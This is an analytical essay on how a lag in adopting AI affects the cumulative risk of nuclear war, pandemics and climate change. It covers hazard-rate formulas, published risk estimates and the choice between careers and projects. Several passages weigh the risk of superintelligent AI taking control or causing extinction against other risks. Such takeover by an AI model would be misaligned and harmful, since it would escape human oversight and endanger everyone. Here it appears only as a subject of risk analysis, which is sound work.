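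Relying on crises to speed up adoption also means that a crisis has to happen first. An emergency vaccine program starts after the outbreak, and a nuclear emergency may leave no time to adopt anything. Crises are most useful for adoption when a near miss or a small disaster frightens governments before a large one happens. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct communications link within eight months and had it working by the end of August 1963.

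### Robots and the industrial explosion

Some people think that AI will overcome physical limits by building machines that build more machines. The most detailed recent case is *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for Coefficient Giving. Binder assumes AGI that can do any remote job and argues that it could also control robots. A $30,000 robot that works day and night, doing work that would otherwise cost $30 an hour, pays for itself in about six weeks.

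He then asks how fast an economy could grow if it no longer needed people to run new factories. The US government publishes tables of what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment each one holds. In a simplified economy with a single product, the highest possible growth rate is

g = (1 − a) / b

where a is the share of output that production uses up as materials and replacements, and b is how much equipment it takes to produce one unit a year. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.72, then g is about 0.69 a year, and the economy doubles in a year. These two values are illustrative, but Binder gets about the same doubling time from the full tables, and well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because nobody could staff so many new factories, so people consume about four fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

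The explosion would start slowly because the world has few robots and few machines for making them. In Binder's model, total production takes several years to double after AGI arrives, and electricity generation takes about four. An economy that did not burn fossil fuels would eventually double about every two years instead of every year. Binder accepts that organizations may need time to adopt AI but thinks this would delay the explosion by a few years at worst, which is small compared with the uncertainty about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

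Denain and Rivière examine the same bottleneck in robot manufacturing. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Current world output of precision gears is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think producers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These estimates leave out robots that help build robots, which would speed up production later.

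Though small compared with the world's workforce, those numbers are large compared with the number of people in some jobs that matter for climate change. The United States has roughly 120,000 power-line workers, so 1 percent of 3 million capable robots would add a quarter to that workforce. If Binder is even half right, labor and equipment will stop limiting the energy transition within a decade or so of AGI.

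Critics doubt both the starting point and the speed. The skeptic in *The Great Inflection?*, Asterisk's debate about AI and growth, notes that the economy has absorbed transformative technologies since the Industrial Revolution without explosive growth. Binder would answer that none of them could replace labor altogether. Asked what would stop a country from banning the robots, he says the work would move elsewhere and "someone would say yes". According to *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Forethought's interview with him, his estimate of yearly doubling holds even under heavy regulation.

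That reply works for a robot factory, which can move to a friendlier country, but not for a power line between two American cities or a country's own missile force. Binder himself writes that whether AI can replace doctors or lawyers is "irrelevant" to how fast the machine economy grows. In a book chapter on the economics of transformative AI, the economist Pascual Restrepo makes a related distinction between bottleneck work, which growth depends on and which AGI takes over, and accessory work, which can remain human without holding growth back. Much of what governs nuclear, pandemic and climate risk could be accessory in this sense. Factories could double their output every year while missile officers still waited for a human order and a vaccine trial still waited for volunteers to fall ill. An industrial explosion would then produce as many solar panels and vaccine doses as anyone wanted,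 but the institutions that decide how to use them would still change at their own pace.

### What would count as evidence

The two sides predict different things once capable AI exists, so some observations could settle part of the dispute. The clearest test compares organizations that get the same model on the same day. Amodei reports that large companies adopt Claude Code many months after start-ups, and the model's abilities can't explain that gap. If hospitals and utilities trail by a similar number of months, the lag is short. If they trail by ten years after AI has matched their own staff on long tasks, Byrnes's fourth step fails for them.

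Benchmarks such as OSWorld 2.0, and the rate at which people intervene in long tasks, help measure how close AI is to being a drop-in worker. Patel expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without having automated all office work. If revenue jumped into the trillions soon after AI learned to learn on the job, that would support his view that AI's limited ability had been holding revenue back. A gradual rise, even though AI could plainly do the work, would count against it.

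Signs that legal constraints are loosening would also support the fast view, such as an insurer covering an AI system's medical decisions without a doctor's signature, a regulator accepting predicted results in place of a large trial, or a legislature setting deadlines for power-line permits and keeping to them. Electricity use is a good indicator of an industrial explosion because almost everything else depends on electricity. World electricity use grew by about 4 percent in 2024, a rate that would double it in roughly 18 years. Binder's four-year doubling requires about 19 percent a year.

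Nuclear forces will provide the least evidence, since governments can adopt AI there without announcing it. Outsiders can still read the published budgets and audits. If Sentinel's software suddenly caught up while its silos stayed late, that would suggest that AI had sped up the software work but not the construction.

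## Adding up the risk over the years of adoption

Each year that AI takes to reach missile forces and health agencies is another year at roughly today's risk of nuclear war or a pandemic. Adding up the risk over those years is simple, but the yearly risk is much harder to estimate. Published estimates for nuclear war range from a few hundredths of a percent to 2 percent a year.

### From a yearly chance to a cumulative one

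Suppose the hazard rate is r and never changes. Divide a year into n equal slices. The chance that nothing happens in one slice is about 1 − r/n, so the chance of a quiet year is (1 − r/n)^n, which approaches exp(−r) as the slices get shorter. The chance of T quiet years in a row is exp(−r × T), and the cumulative risk is the rest:

P = 1 − exp(−r × T)

At an illustrative rate of 1 percent a year, the cumulative risk P is 4.9 percent over 5 years, 13.9 percent over 15 and 25.9 percent over 30. It passes 50 percent after 69 years. Multiplying 1 percent by 30 gives 30 percent, which is too high because it counts a future with two wars twice.

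### When adoption changes the rate

AI could lower the rate as it spreads, or raise it. A simple way to include this is

r(t) = r₀ × (1 − e × A(t))

where r₀ is today's rate, A(t) is the share of adoption in year t on the logistic curve, and e is the effect of full adoption. If e is 1, full adoption removes the hazard. If e is 0.5, it halves the hazard, and if e is −0.5, it raises the hazard by half. The cumulative risk is then

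P = 1 − exp(−H), with H = r₀ × (T − e × S)

H is the total exposure, meaning the yearly rates added up over the period. S adds up A(t) in the same way, so it counts how many years of full adoption the partial adoption amounts to. For the logistic curve with midpoint m and speed k,

S = (1/k) × ln[(1 + exp(k(T − m))) / (1 + exp(−k × m))]

With illustrative inputs of r₀ = 1 percent, a midpoint 20 years from now, k = 0.2 and a period of 50 years, S is 29.9 years.

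| Effect of full adoption | e | Total exposure H | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 39% |
| Halves the rate | 0.5 | 0.35 | 30% |
| Removes the hazard | 1 | 0.20 | 18% |
| Raises the rate by half | −0.5 | 0.65 | 48% |

Even a perfect remedy leaves an 18 percent chance of disaster, less than half the original risk. The exposure in that case is almost exactly r₀ × m, or 1 percent a year times 20 years. The adoption curve is symmetrical, so the risk that early adopters remove before the midpoint roughly equals the risk that late adopters leave after it. The speed k therefore hardly matters if the midpoint is fixed. Doubling k to 0.4 changes the exposure by less than half a percent of its value, whereas moving the midpoint from year 20 to year 10 cuts the cumulative risk from 18 to 10 percent. The midpoint is counted from today, so it includes the capability lag as well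 as the adoption lag.

The formula assumes that half the adoption brings half the benefit. That may be reasonable for a hazard that every country contributes to, but outbreaks depend more on the countries that are slowest to adopt. If the hazard stayed at 1 percent a year until adoption reached 90 percent, in year 31, and then vanished, the total risk would be 27 percent instead of 18.

Attackers may also adopt AI before defenders do. Suppose attackers' use of AI raises the annual rate by up to half, with half of that increase arriving by year 5, while defenders still remove the hazard, half of it by year 20. The rate climbs to about 1.2 percent within the first decade before it falls, and the 50-year risk is about 24 percent.

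Warming depends on total emissions, not on whether a single event happens, so the climate calculation adds up emissions over the same adoption curve. If emissions started at 40 billion tons a year and fell in proportion to adoption, the total would be about 40 × 20 = 800 billion tons, or 0.36 °C of further warming. Tipping points require both kinds of calculation, because the chance of crossing one depends on how much warming has already built up.

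### Estimates for nuclear war

Engineers estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into steps, some of which have happened before. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman illustrates this with the Concorde, a supersonic airliner. In its 2000 crash, a tire burst and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the plane went down. No Concorde had crashed before, but its tires had failed at 10 to 100 times the rate of ordinary airliners' tires. More than a tenth of those failures had punctured a tank, so anyone who had studied the first two steps could have seen the danger.

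Hellman, a Stanford engineer who helped invent public key cryptography, applied this to nuclear war in 2008. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) sets out his chain of probabilities, which covers only crises over Cuba. He estimated that events that could start such a crisis occur at a rate of 6 percent a year, that each has a 33 percent chance of becoming a major crisis, and that a major crisis has a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying these gives a 0.2 to 1 percent chance of nuclear use a year. Hellman reported 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year for full-scale war, which implies that the use of one weapon has about a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to full-scale war.

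Hellman has since replaced the chain with an estimate based on upper and lower bounds. In *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), he argues that 10 percent a year is too high, because the world has come through some 60 years of nuclear deterrence without nuclear use, and that 0.1 percent is too low, because it would mean that current policies could last about a thousand years. That leaves a risk on the order of 1 percent a year, with a range from roughly 0.3 to 3 percent.

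Sixty-six quiet years are strong evidence against a constant risk as high as 10 percent a year, because the chance of that many quiet years would then be about 1 in 700. That chance is 14 percent at a risk of 3 percent a year, 52 percent at 1 percent and 94 percent at 0.1 percent, so the record does little to show which of these lower rates is right.

The lower bound depends on how dangerous a major crisis is. There has been one crisis like the Cuban missile crisis in 66 years, so Hellman expects about fifteen in a thousand years and thinks it likely that at least one would end in nuclear war. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. With one such crisis every 66 years, the yearly risk is 0.5 to 0.8 percent on Kennedy's odds and about 0.015 percent on Bundy's,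 which is well below Hellman's lower bound. Even on Kennedy's odds, the yearly risk reaches 1 percent only if smaller crises, accidents and wars outside the American and Russian rivalry add substantially to it.

Hellman argues that evidence that came out later supports the higher odds. American destroyers forced Soviet submarines to the surface without knowing that they carried nuclear torpedoes. According to a crew member, one captain ordered his torpedo armed before a fellow officer talked him out of firing it. Hellman suggests a 25 percent chance of nuclear use for that episode alone, because one of the two officers wanted to fire. The estimate is very rough, as he concedes, but a figure near zero would also be hard to defend.

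Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds*, applied Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to Cold War history. He counted several routes to nuclear war, including one that begins with a conventional war, and found an expected probability above 50 percent for the whole period. *Time to nuclear Armageddon* converts this to 1.4 percent a year. It also lists a 2013 estimate by Anthony Barrett and colleagues of 0.0001 to 7 percent a year, a range too wide to rule out much. The annual risk is unlikely to have been a constant 7 percent, since that would imply a 99 percent chance of a war by now.

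The other main approach is to ask people for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose 169 forecasters included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on geopolitical questions. One question was the chance that nuclear weapons would cut the human population by at least 10 percent, or more than 800 million people today. The median expert gave 3.4 percent by 2050 and 8 percent by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 1.8 and 4 percent.

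The institute then ran a larger survey on nuclear war, which Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent. The median among 401 members of the public was 10 percent.

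Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* combines historical evidence, expert views and forecasts to estimate the risk at about 0.38 percent a year. The most recent estimate is in Particle.news' *Nobel Physicist David Gross Puts Nuclear-War Risk at 2% a Year*, which summarizes a 2026 interview. Gross cited the war in Europe, strikes on Iran and the decay of arms control, called his number crude, and described it as an outlook of about 35 years. At 2 percent a year, the chance of a nuclear war reaches one half after about 35 years, and the average wait is 50 years.

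The table converts the main estimates to yearly rates and extends each one over 30 years, as if it stayed constant.

| Estimate | Event | Per year | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war that starts with a crisis over Cuba | 0.02–0.5% | 0.6–14% |
| Hellman, later estimate | Major nuclear war | 1% (0.3–3%) | 26% (9–59%) |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war | 1.4% | 34% |
| Rethink Priorities | Nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia | 0.38% | 11% |
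| 2022 tournament, experts | Population falls by at least 10% | 0.12% | 3.5% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Population falls by at least 10% | 0.063% | 1.9% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.24% | 7% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 1.4% |

The forecasts differ only partly because they cover different events. Any war that kills a tenth of humanity also kills more than 10 million people, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet superforecasters in 2022 gave the larger event a higher yearly chance than superforecasters in 2024 gave the smaller one. The groups and dates were different, and the numbers are small, but we can't use forecasts this inconsistent to decide whether the true rate is 0.05 or 0.1 percent.

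The superforecasters' record also does not settle whether they or the experts are right. Williams and colleagues note that most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within six months. Experts, for their part, may have overestimated risk before. In 2005 the median estimate among 79 security specialists was a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and none occurred.

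### Estimates for pandemics

Pandemics have happened often enough to allow some statistics. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) fits a probability distribution to the intensities of epidemics recorded worldwide since 1600, with intensity defined as deaths divided by world population and by the epidemic's duration. The chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu has ranged from 0.27 to 1.75 percent a year, according to Marani and colleagues' conference summary. It is now near the bottom of that range, at about once in 400 years (95 percent confidence interval 332 to 489), or 0.25 percent a year and about 7 percent over 30 years.

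The interval is too narrow as a guide to the future because it covers statistical error in estimating today's rate but not changes in the rate itself. Marani and colleagues estimate that the yearly chance of extreme epidemics could rise as much as threefold in the coming decades as people disturb more wildlife habitat and more diseases jump from animals. At three times today's rate, the 30-year risk would be about 20 percent.

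A less severe event is much more likely. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a Center for Global Development paper, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) used the kind of model that insurers use for hurricanes. It simulates how outbreaks with different properties spread around the world and produces a catalog of possible years. According to *Global health 2050*, the team simulated tens of thousands of respiratory pandemics. They estimated a 2 to 3 percent yearly chance of a pandemic with COVID-19's death toll, which implies a 26 to 36 percent chance over 15 years and 45 to 59 percent over 30 years.

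Neither study estimates how much AI would add to the risk through deliberate misuse. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists about this in a 2025 survey on language models and biological risk. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent a year. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if language models came to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work, and fell back to 0.4 percent with safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders. Over 30 years, these constant annual rates would give about a 9, 36 and 11 percent chance of at least one such epidemic.

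In the adoption formula, a jump from 0.3 to 1.5 percent corresponds to e = −4, far larger than the illustrative −0.5. Most of the experts did not expect models to reach that level until after 2030, but tests reported in the same study suggested that one model already had. However, the randomized trial with beginners suggested that written tests overstate how much models help in the lab.

### Why the sum is fragile

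All these totals depend heavily on a handful of events. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* (2025) disputes a widely cited estimate that viral outbreaks kill 3.3 million people a year on average. The 1918 flu alone raises that average almost tenfold. Starting the record in 1920 instead of 1918 therefore gives a much lower average, although today's viruses are the same either way. Madhav and colleagues' simulated average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics also combines many quiet years with a few terrible ones.

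There has been no nuclear war of the relevant kind to count, so estimates of the risk have to rely on near misses. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which tails means peace. Sixty-six tails in a row are some evidence about the odds, but a coin that teetered on its edge in 1962 is stronger evidence. How much stronger is open to dispute, because a near miss shows both that the world came close to war and that something stopped it. Readers who credit Petrov's judgment in 1983 to sound training will infer a lower rate than those who credit it to luck. Vinton Cerf, a co-inventor of the internet and Hellman's partner in the 2021 exchange, thinks there have been too many lucky escapes for a number to add anything, and that people can twist numbers to fit the conclusion they want.

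A constant rate also does not reflect how unevenly the risk falls over time. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk in the nuclear deterrence era, but he uses a constant rate because nobody knows when the next such month will come. Conditional forecasts show the same bunching. The median expert in Williams and colleagues' survey gave a 25 percent chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030, and said that an invasion would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by about 2.3. If we apply both figures to the 5 percent baseline, the risk is 11.5 percent with an invasion and about 2.8 percent without one. The quarter of possible futures with an invasion would then account for more than half the risk. This is approximate, because medians of separate questions need not fit together exactly. An AI system that arrived in 2040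 would be too late to help if the dangerous years came in the late 2020s.

The hazards are also not independent. Suppose nuclear war and a severe pandemic each have a 20 percent chance over some period. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 36 percent and the chance of both is 4 percent. If the chance of a pandemic is 40 percent in futures with a war but still 20 percent overall, the chance of at least one falls to 32 percent and the chance of both doubles to 8 percent. Simply adding the hazards therefore overstates the chance that something goes wrong and understates how bad the worst cases are.

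Uncertainty about the yearly rate also changes the total risk. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8 percent, it averages 1 percent, but the 30-year risk is 23.8 percent, compared with 25.9 percent for a known rate of 1 percent. At the high rate, the disaster will often happen early, so later years can add little to the total. Years without a disaster are also evidence for the low rate. After 30 years without a war, the probability of the low rate would rise to 62 percent, and the expected yearly risk would fall to about 0.8 percent.

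That result holds only when the average rate stays fixed. Hellman's 1 percent is the geometric midpoint of a range from about 0.3 to 3 percent. If 0.3 and 3 percent were equally likely, the average would be 1.65 percent and the 30-year risk 34 percent. Treating the estimate as exactly 1 percent will therefore probably understate the long-run risk.

A forecaster's estimate of nuclear risk up to 2045 may already account for AI, as either a danger or a remedy. Using that estimate as r₀ in the formula and then adjusting it for adoption would count AI's effect twice. Avoiding this requires an estimate with stated assumptions about AI, which few forecasters provide.

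### Catastrophe and extinction

A war that kills 10 million people is a catastrophe, but more than 99.8 percent of humanity would survive it. Estimates of the chance of extinction are far lower than estimates of the chance of catastrophe, and the ratio between them varies by risk. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks. For natural pandemics, the median answer was a 5 percent chance of more than a billion deaths before 2100 and a 0.05 percent chance of extinction, a ratio of 100 to 1. For engineered pandemics, the figures were 10 and 2 percent, a ratio of 5 to 1. Respondents evidently thought that an engineered pathogen might leave few survivors, which no natural pathogen has done in recorded history.

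The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, over the next century. He puts it at 0.01 percent from natural pandemics, about 3 percent from engineered pandemics and about 0.1 percent from nuclear war.

Some estimates for nuclear extinction are lower still, by a factor of more than a million. One calculation has three steps:

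1. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 29 percent chance, in January 2024, that somebody would detonate a nuclear weapon in war before 2050. This comes to 1.31 percent a year.
2. A simulation of how many weapons would explode, how many would hit cities, and how much soot would rise and dim the sun gives a 4.2 percent chance that the world could then not grow enough food, even if people shared it equally and fed livestock crops to humans.
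3. The chance that such a shortage kills everyone is taken as one in a million.

The product is about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one chance in 1.8 billion per year. The geometric mean of this and an even lower figure based on the death tolls of past wars is about 6 in a trillion.

The first two steps use forecasts and climate models, which can be disputed in the ordinary way. The third step, a one-in-a-million chance, has the largest effect on the result. It comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. That lifespan reflects how often mammals die out under normal conditions, and it's not obvious why it should apply during a nuclear famine. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who worked on nuclear winter, guessed a 0.001 to 0.01 percent chance of human extinction after a war that put 150 million tons of soot into the stratosphere. His guess is 10 to 100 times the figure in the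 third step, although it assumes more soot than the calculation does.

Some people would probably survive, because some countries would still grow more food than they needed, and unequal distribution, however cruel, would keep part of the population alive. The calculation provides much less evidence about whether the survivors could rebuild, or what kind of society they would build. Its author thinks full recovery is very likely, even after a collapse. Someone who doubts that will care more about the risk of catastrophe and find the extinction figure irrelevant.

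### Setting the yearly risk against the risk of AI itself

If nuclear, pandemic and climate risks add up every year, getting advanced AI sooner would reduce the total, provided the AI was safe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) weighs this benefit against the danger from AI itself, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A *state risk* builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, as nuclear risk does. A *step risk* comes once, with a particular transition, such as the creation of an AI far more capable than people.

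The model starts from a guess that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. It assumes that each further year of safety research lowers that risk by about one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. For the risks of waiting, it uses Ord's estimates for nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and other natural disasters, which add up to about 0.003 percent a year. On these numbers, a year's delay removes roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds.

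The answer depends heavily on which risks are included. Other dangerous technologies also bring step risks. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and for unforeseen or other technological dangers add up to about 8 percent for the century, close to his 10 percent for AI. If a safe superintelligence would protect the world against those dangers, delaying it could raise the total risk. The one-point-a-year figure is also a guess, and the paper gives a reason to doubt that it is constant. Safety research becomes more useful as the AI systems it studies become more like the dangerous ones, so a year of delay now might help less than a year of delay just before superintelligence arrives.

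Counting catastrophes instead of existential risks changes the comparison even more. At Hellman's estimate of 1 percent a year, a year of delay adds as much probability of a major nuclear war as it removes from the risk of an AI catastrophe. But most people would survive most nuclear wars, while the AI catastrophe in the model might kill everyone, so weighing the two also requires a judgment about severity.

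The model also assumes that a safe superintelligence would end the other risks as soon as it existed. With an adoption lag, exposure continues after it arrives. If AI came ten years sooner and institutions took just as long to adopt it, the midpoint would come ten years earlier and total exposure at 1 percent a year would fall by 0.10. If institutions had less time to prepare, as Forethought suggests they would, and adoption took four years longer, the midpoint would come only six years earlier and exposure would fall by 0.06. Ten years of safety research would be lost in both cases.

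## What the lag means for work on nuclear, pandemic and climate risk

Someone choosing between a career in nuclear policy and one in AI safety might ask whether the older dangers will still matter by the time their work has an effect. That depends partly on how slowly advanced AI is adopted, but the choice also depends on the value of whatever else they could do.

### Less time for disaster to strike

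The case for leaving nuclear and pandemic work starts from the idea that this work prevents less harm if transformative AI will soon end the danger. Suppose nuclear war has a 0.5 percent chance of breaking out each year until transformative AI arrives and ends the danger. The chance of a war before then is 22 percent if AI is 50 years away and 7 percent if it is 15 years away. A treaty that halved the yearly risk would therefore prevent about a third as much expected harm if the wait is 15 years rather than 50.

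If the danger lasts another 20 years while institutions adopt the AI, the chances rise to 30 and 16 percent, so the earlier arrival cuts the risk at stake by a little under half instead of two thirds. The effects of some work could also outlast the transition. Before industry spread, people campaigned for democracy and against slavery, and they helped to shape the industrial world that followed. A working hotline between two rival governments might likewise be as useful after transformative AI as before it.

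### Three arguments for dropping other work

In an essay on short AI timelines, Rethink Priorities researchers consider the stronger claim that AI makes work on other problems practically useless. They find three arguments for this claim and reject all of them.

One argument is that AI that does what people want will solve these problems better than people can. Rethink Priorities answers that anyone who says this should explain how AI would do it, because many of these problems have persisted for reasons other than a shortage of intelligence. For example, if AI obeys the law, somebody still has to change the laws that block a power line. The same argument would also apply to AI safety research, which a sufficiently capable AI could do better than people, yet few people conclude that today's safety research is pointless.

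Other work still matters even if uncontrollable AI might kill everyone. A nuclear war could also wreck most other projects, yet hardly anyone thinks the world should stop working on everything else to prevent one. AI may well be more likely to cause extinction, but that is a difference of degree. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent should still expect other work to keep about 90 percent of its value.

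Others argue that AI will change the world so unpredictably that it is better to save money and wait. Rethink Priorities replies that if AI is as likely to help a plan as to hinder it, the plan may still be the best one available. If funders wait, experts will also leave fields that stop hiring them, and a government that wanted to verify an arms agreement in 2040 could not quickly replace them. The same uncertainty makes it harder to know which work on AI will be useful.

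Work on nuclear, pandemic and climate risk may also help the arrival of AI go well. Disease surveillance and the habit of sharing data across borders could be useful in an AI emergency, and countries under less strain might cooperate more readily. The researchers don't claim that this is the most effective way to make AI safe.

### Which problems AI could solve

In place of a general rule, Rethink Priorities suggests judging each project by four questions:

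1. How many separate things have to go right, such as the science, the economics, the politics and public attitudes?
2. Is AI good at those things?
3. Will people who want the opposite result also use AI?
4. When does the project pay off?

Vaccine design does well on the first three questions. It is mostly a scientific problem, AI is already useful for it, and only bioweapon makers are trying to make diseases harder to treat. Arms control does badly because it depends on political agreement and each government would use AI to look for an advantage. Decarbonization is mixed. Cheaper solar panels will spread if people choose to buy them, but building a power line requires the consent of landowners, who can use AI to write objections.

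### Undercut or outweighed

AI *undercuts* a project if the project will achieve less because of AI. Work on AI *outweighs* a project if the project achieves as much as ever but AI work achieves more. A commenter on the essay objected that most people who favor AI work do so because they think it is far more important, and that a reply about undercutting does not address that reason.

The most serious objection to the essay is that choosing between causes requires comparing how much harm the same money would prevent in each. Suppose a million dollars spent on pandemic defense prevents 10 units of harm, and the same money spent on AI safety prevents 50. AI safety is then the better choice even if AI never reduces the 10. But if AI cuts the 10 to 3 and the same money spent on AI safety prevents only 2, pandemic defense is still the better choice.

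Rethink Priorities answered that it had deliberately left out the comparison and that it doubts AI work is always best. Some climate projects might have very large effects in areas where AI will contribute little. The best choice also depends on what other funders are doing and what a particular person is good at.

A more moderate version of the original claim is that transformative AI lowers the expected value of other work by 50 to 90 percent. A project that kept 30 percent of its value might still deserve much less money than it gets now. Rethink Priorities agrees that AI can greatly reduce the value of many projects, but rejects any standard discount because AI can also make a project more valuable. AI might, for example, increase the value of controls on the ingredients of biological weapons. Another commenter warned that people who ask only whether their work has become useless will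 tend to find reasons to carry on, and the researchers accepted that this is a risk. The commenter said people should ask whether they could achieve substantially more by doing something else.

Evidence about adoption helps set the discount. It can't show whether AI work is worth more, which depends mainly on how dangerous AI is and how far additional people or money would reduce the danger.

### A project that pays off in year 8

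Suppose a new warning radar takes eight years to build and then reduces the risk of nuclear war for 20 years, until year 28. Suppose also, for simplicity, that AI makes the radar redundant at the end of a single lag, counted from today. The table compares the radar with two quicker projects, one that works from year 1 to year 6 and one that works from year 1 to year 21.

| Lag | Radar (years 8–28) | Quick project (years 1–6) | Quick and durable project (years 1–21) |
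|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 useful years | 4 | 4 |
| 25 years | 17 | 5 | 20 |
| Even chance of each | 8.5 | 4.5 | 12 |

Planning for the average lag of 15 years would give the radar only seven useful years. This undervalues it, because a short lag can reduce its value only to zero, while a long lag adds a lot. At equal cost and equal yearly effect, the radar is worth more than the quick project if the chance of a long lag is more than one in four. It is never worth more than the project that is both quick and durable.

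If AI only halves the hazard, the radar keeps half its value after the lag. Its total value is then equivalent to 10 full years of use with a 5-year lag and 18.5 with a 25-year lag, or about 14 on average. If AI raises the hazard by 50% until institutions catch up and then removes it, each useful year prevents 50% more harm, and the average rises from 8.5 to almost 13.

### Sorting real projects

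A longer lag makes nearly all of this work more valuable, especially projects that take a long time to produce results. The table sorts the main types of work and gives rough judgments of how long each takes to produce results, based on the delays each system has shown.

| Project | When it pays off | Who has to act | Rank as the lag lengthens | If AI raises the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Within a year or two | A few leaders and officials | Falls, though they stay useful | Gain |
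| Missile warning upgrades | 5 to 15 years | Armed forces and legislators | Rises | Gain, if the sensors stay independent |
| Vaccine stockpiles | Months to a few years | Health agencies and manufacturers | Falls, unless governments renew them | Gain against known diseases, less against new ones |
| Air filtration | Years for key sites, decades for most buildings | Very many building owners | Rises | Gains a lot |
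| Early retirement of coal plants | The day a plant closes | Owners, regulators and lenders | Rises | Little change |
| Transmission lines | 5 to 15 years | Utilities, regulators and landowners | Rises | Gain if AI adds to electricity demand |
| Adaptation to warming | Months for heat warnings, decades for sea walls | Mostly local governments | Little change | Little change |

Hotlines are cheap and quick, and AI can't replace two leaders' willingness to answer a call. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists $440,000 for a project on crisis channels between nuclear rivals. If AI gives leaders less time to decide, a tested way to ask an adversary what is happening becomes more valuable.

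Vaccine doses expire, so a stockpile bought once is a quick but short-lived project. Respirators last longer. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, demonstrated a reusable model in an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. It has a 20-year shelf life and filters out about 99 percent of particles. A government purchase of such respirators next year would roughly match the quick and durable project in the table.

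People disagree about whether to fit air filters and germicidal ultraviolet lamps everywhere. One commenter on AI timelines would give up on this because it would take too long, and would work on early warning and rapid responses after an outbreak starts. Snyder-Beattie, according to Coefficient Giving, thinks that ubiquitous protective equipment, air filters and ultraviolet light could remove the vast majority of existential biological risk. He also told 80,000 Hours that there is enough propylene glycol, a chemical in theater fog machines that damages the membranes of pathogens, to treat the air in basically all American industrial buildings around the clock. If that works in practice, a government could protect power stations and food factories during an outbreak long before every school had better ventilation.

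A 1,000-megawatt coal plant like the one in the earlier example emits about 4.2 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Closing it in year 2 produces a lasting cut in emissions of about 13 million tons if AI would otherwise have closed it in year 5, and about 97 million if AI would have closed it in year 25.

The value of new transmission lines depends less on slow AI adoption than their long construction time suggests. A line that opens in 2038 would be late if AI had already transformed the energy system, but cheap solar farms designed by AI would also need lines to carry their power to cities. Among climate investments, adaptation depends least on how fast AI spreads, because the warming that has already happened will persist and the seas will keep rising either way.

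If AI raises the hazards, the value of biosecurity work rises more than that of nuclear or climate work. In its 2026 request for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving says one reason for the work is that AI could make it easier for bad actors to pursue novel biological weapons.

### Whether short timelines deserve more attention

Some people who expect a wide range of possible dates for transformative AI still plan mainly for the early ones. They reason that few others are preparing for an early arrival and that the danger of AI taking control is greatest in that case. Forethought argues that a strategy's *leverage*, the effect it would have under a given timeline, is not obviously highest on the shortest timelines. A longer wait gives people more time to train researchers, raise money and understand the problem.

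Two Forethought researchers each estimated how good the future would be if AI did not take over, assuming that AI research became fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Both rated 2035 best, one by 29 percent over 2027 and the other by 54 percent. By these estimates, a reduction in takeover risk would have to be 29 to 54 percent larger in the 2027 case to do as much good as in the 2035 case. They think that work on other aspects of the future, such as preventing a small group from seizing power, does the most good for a given effort if AI is at least ten years away.

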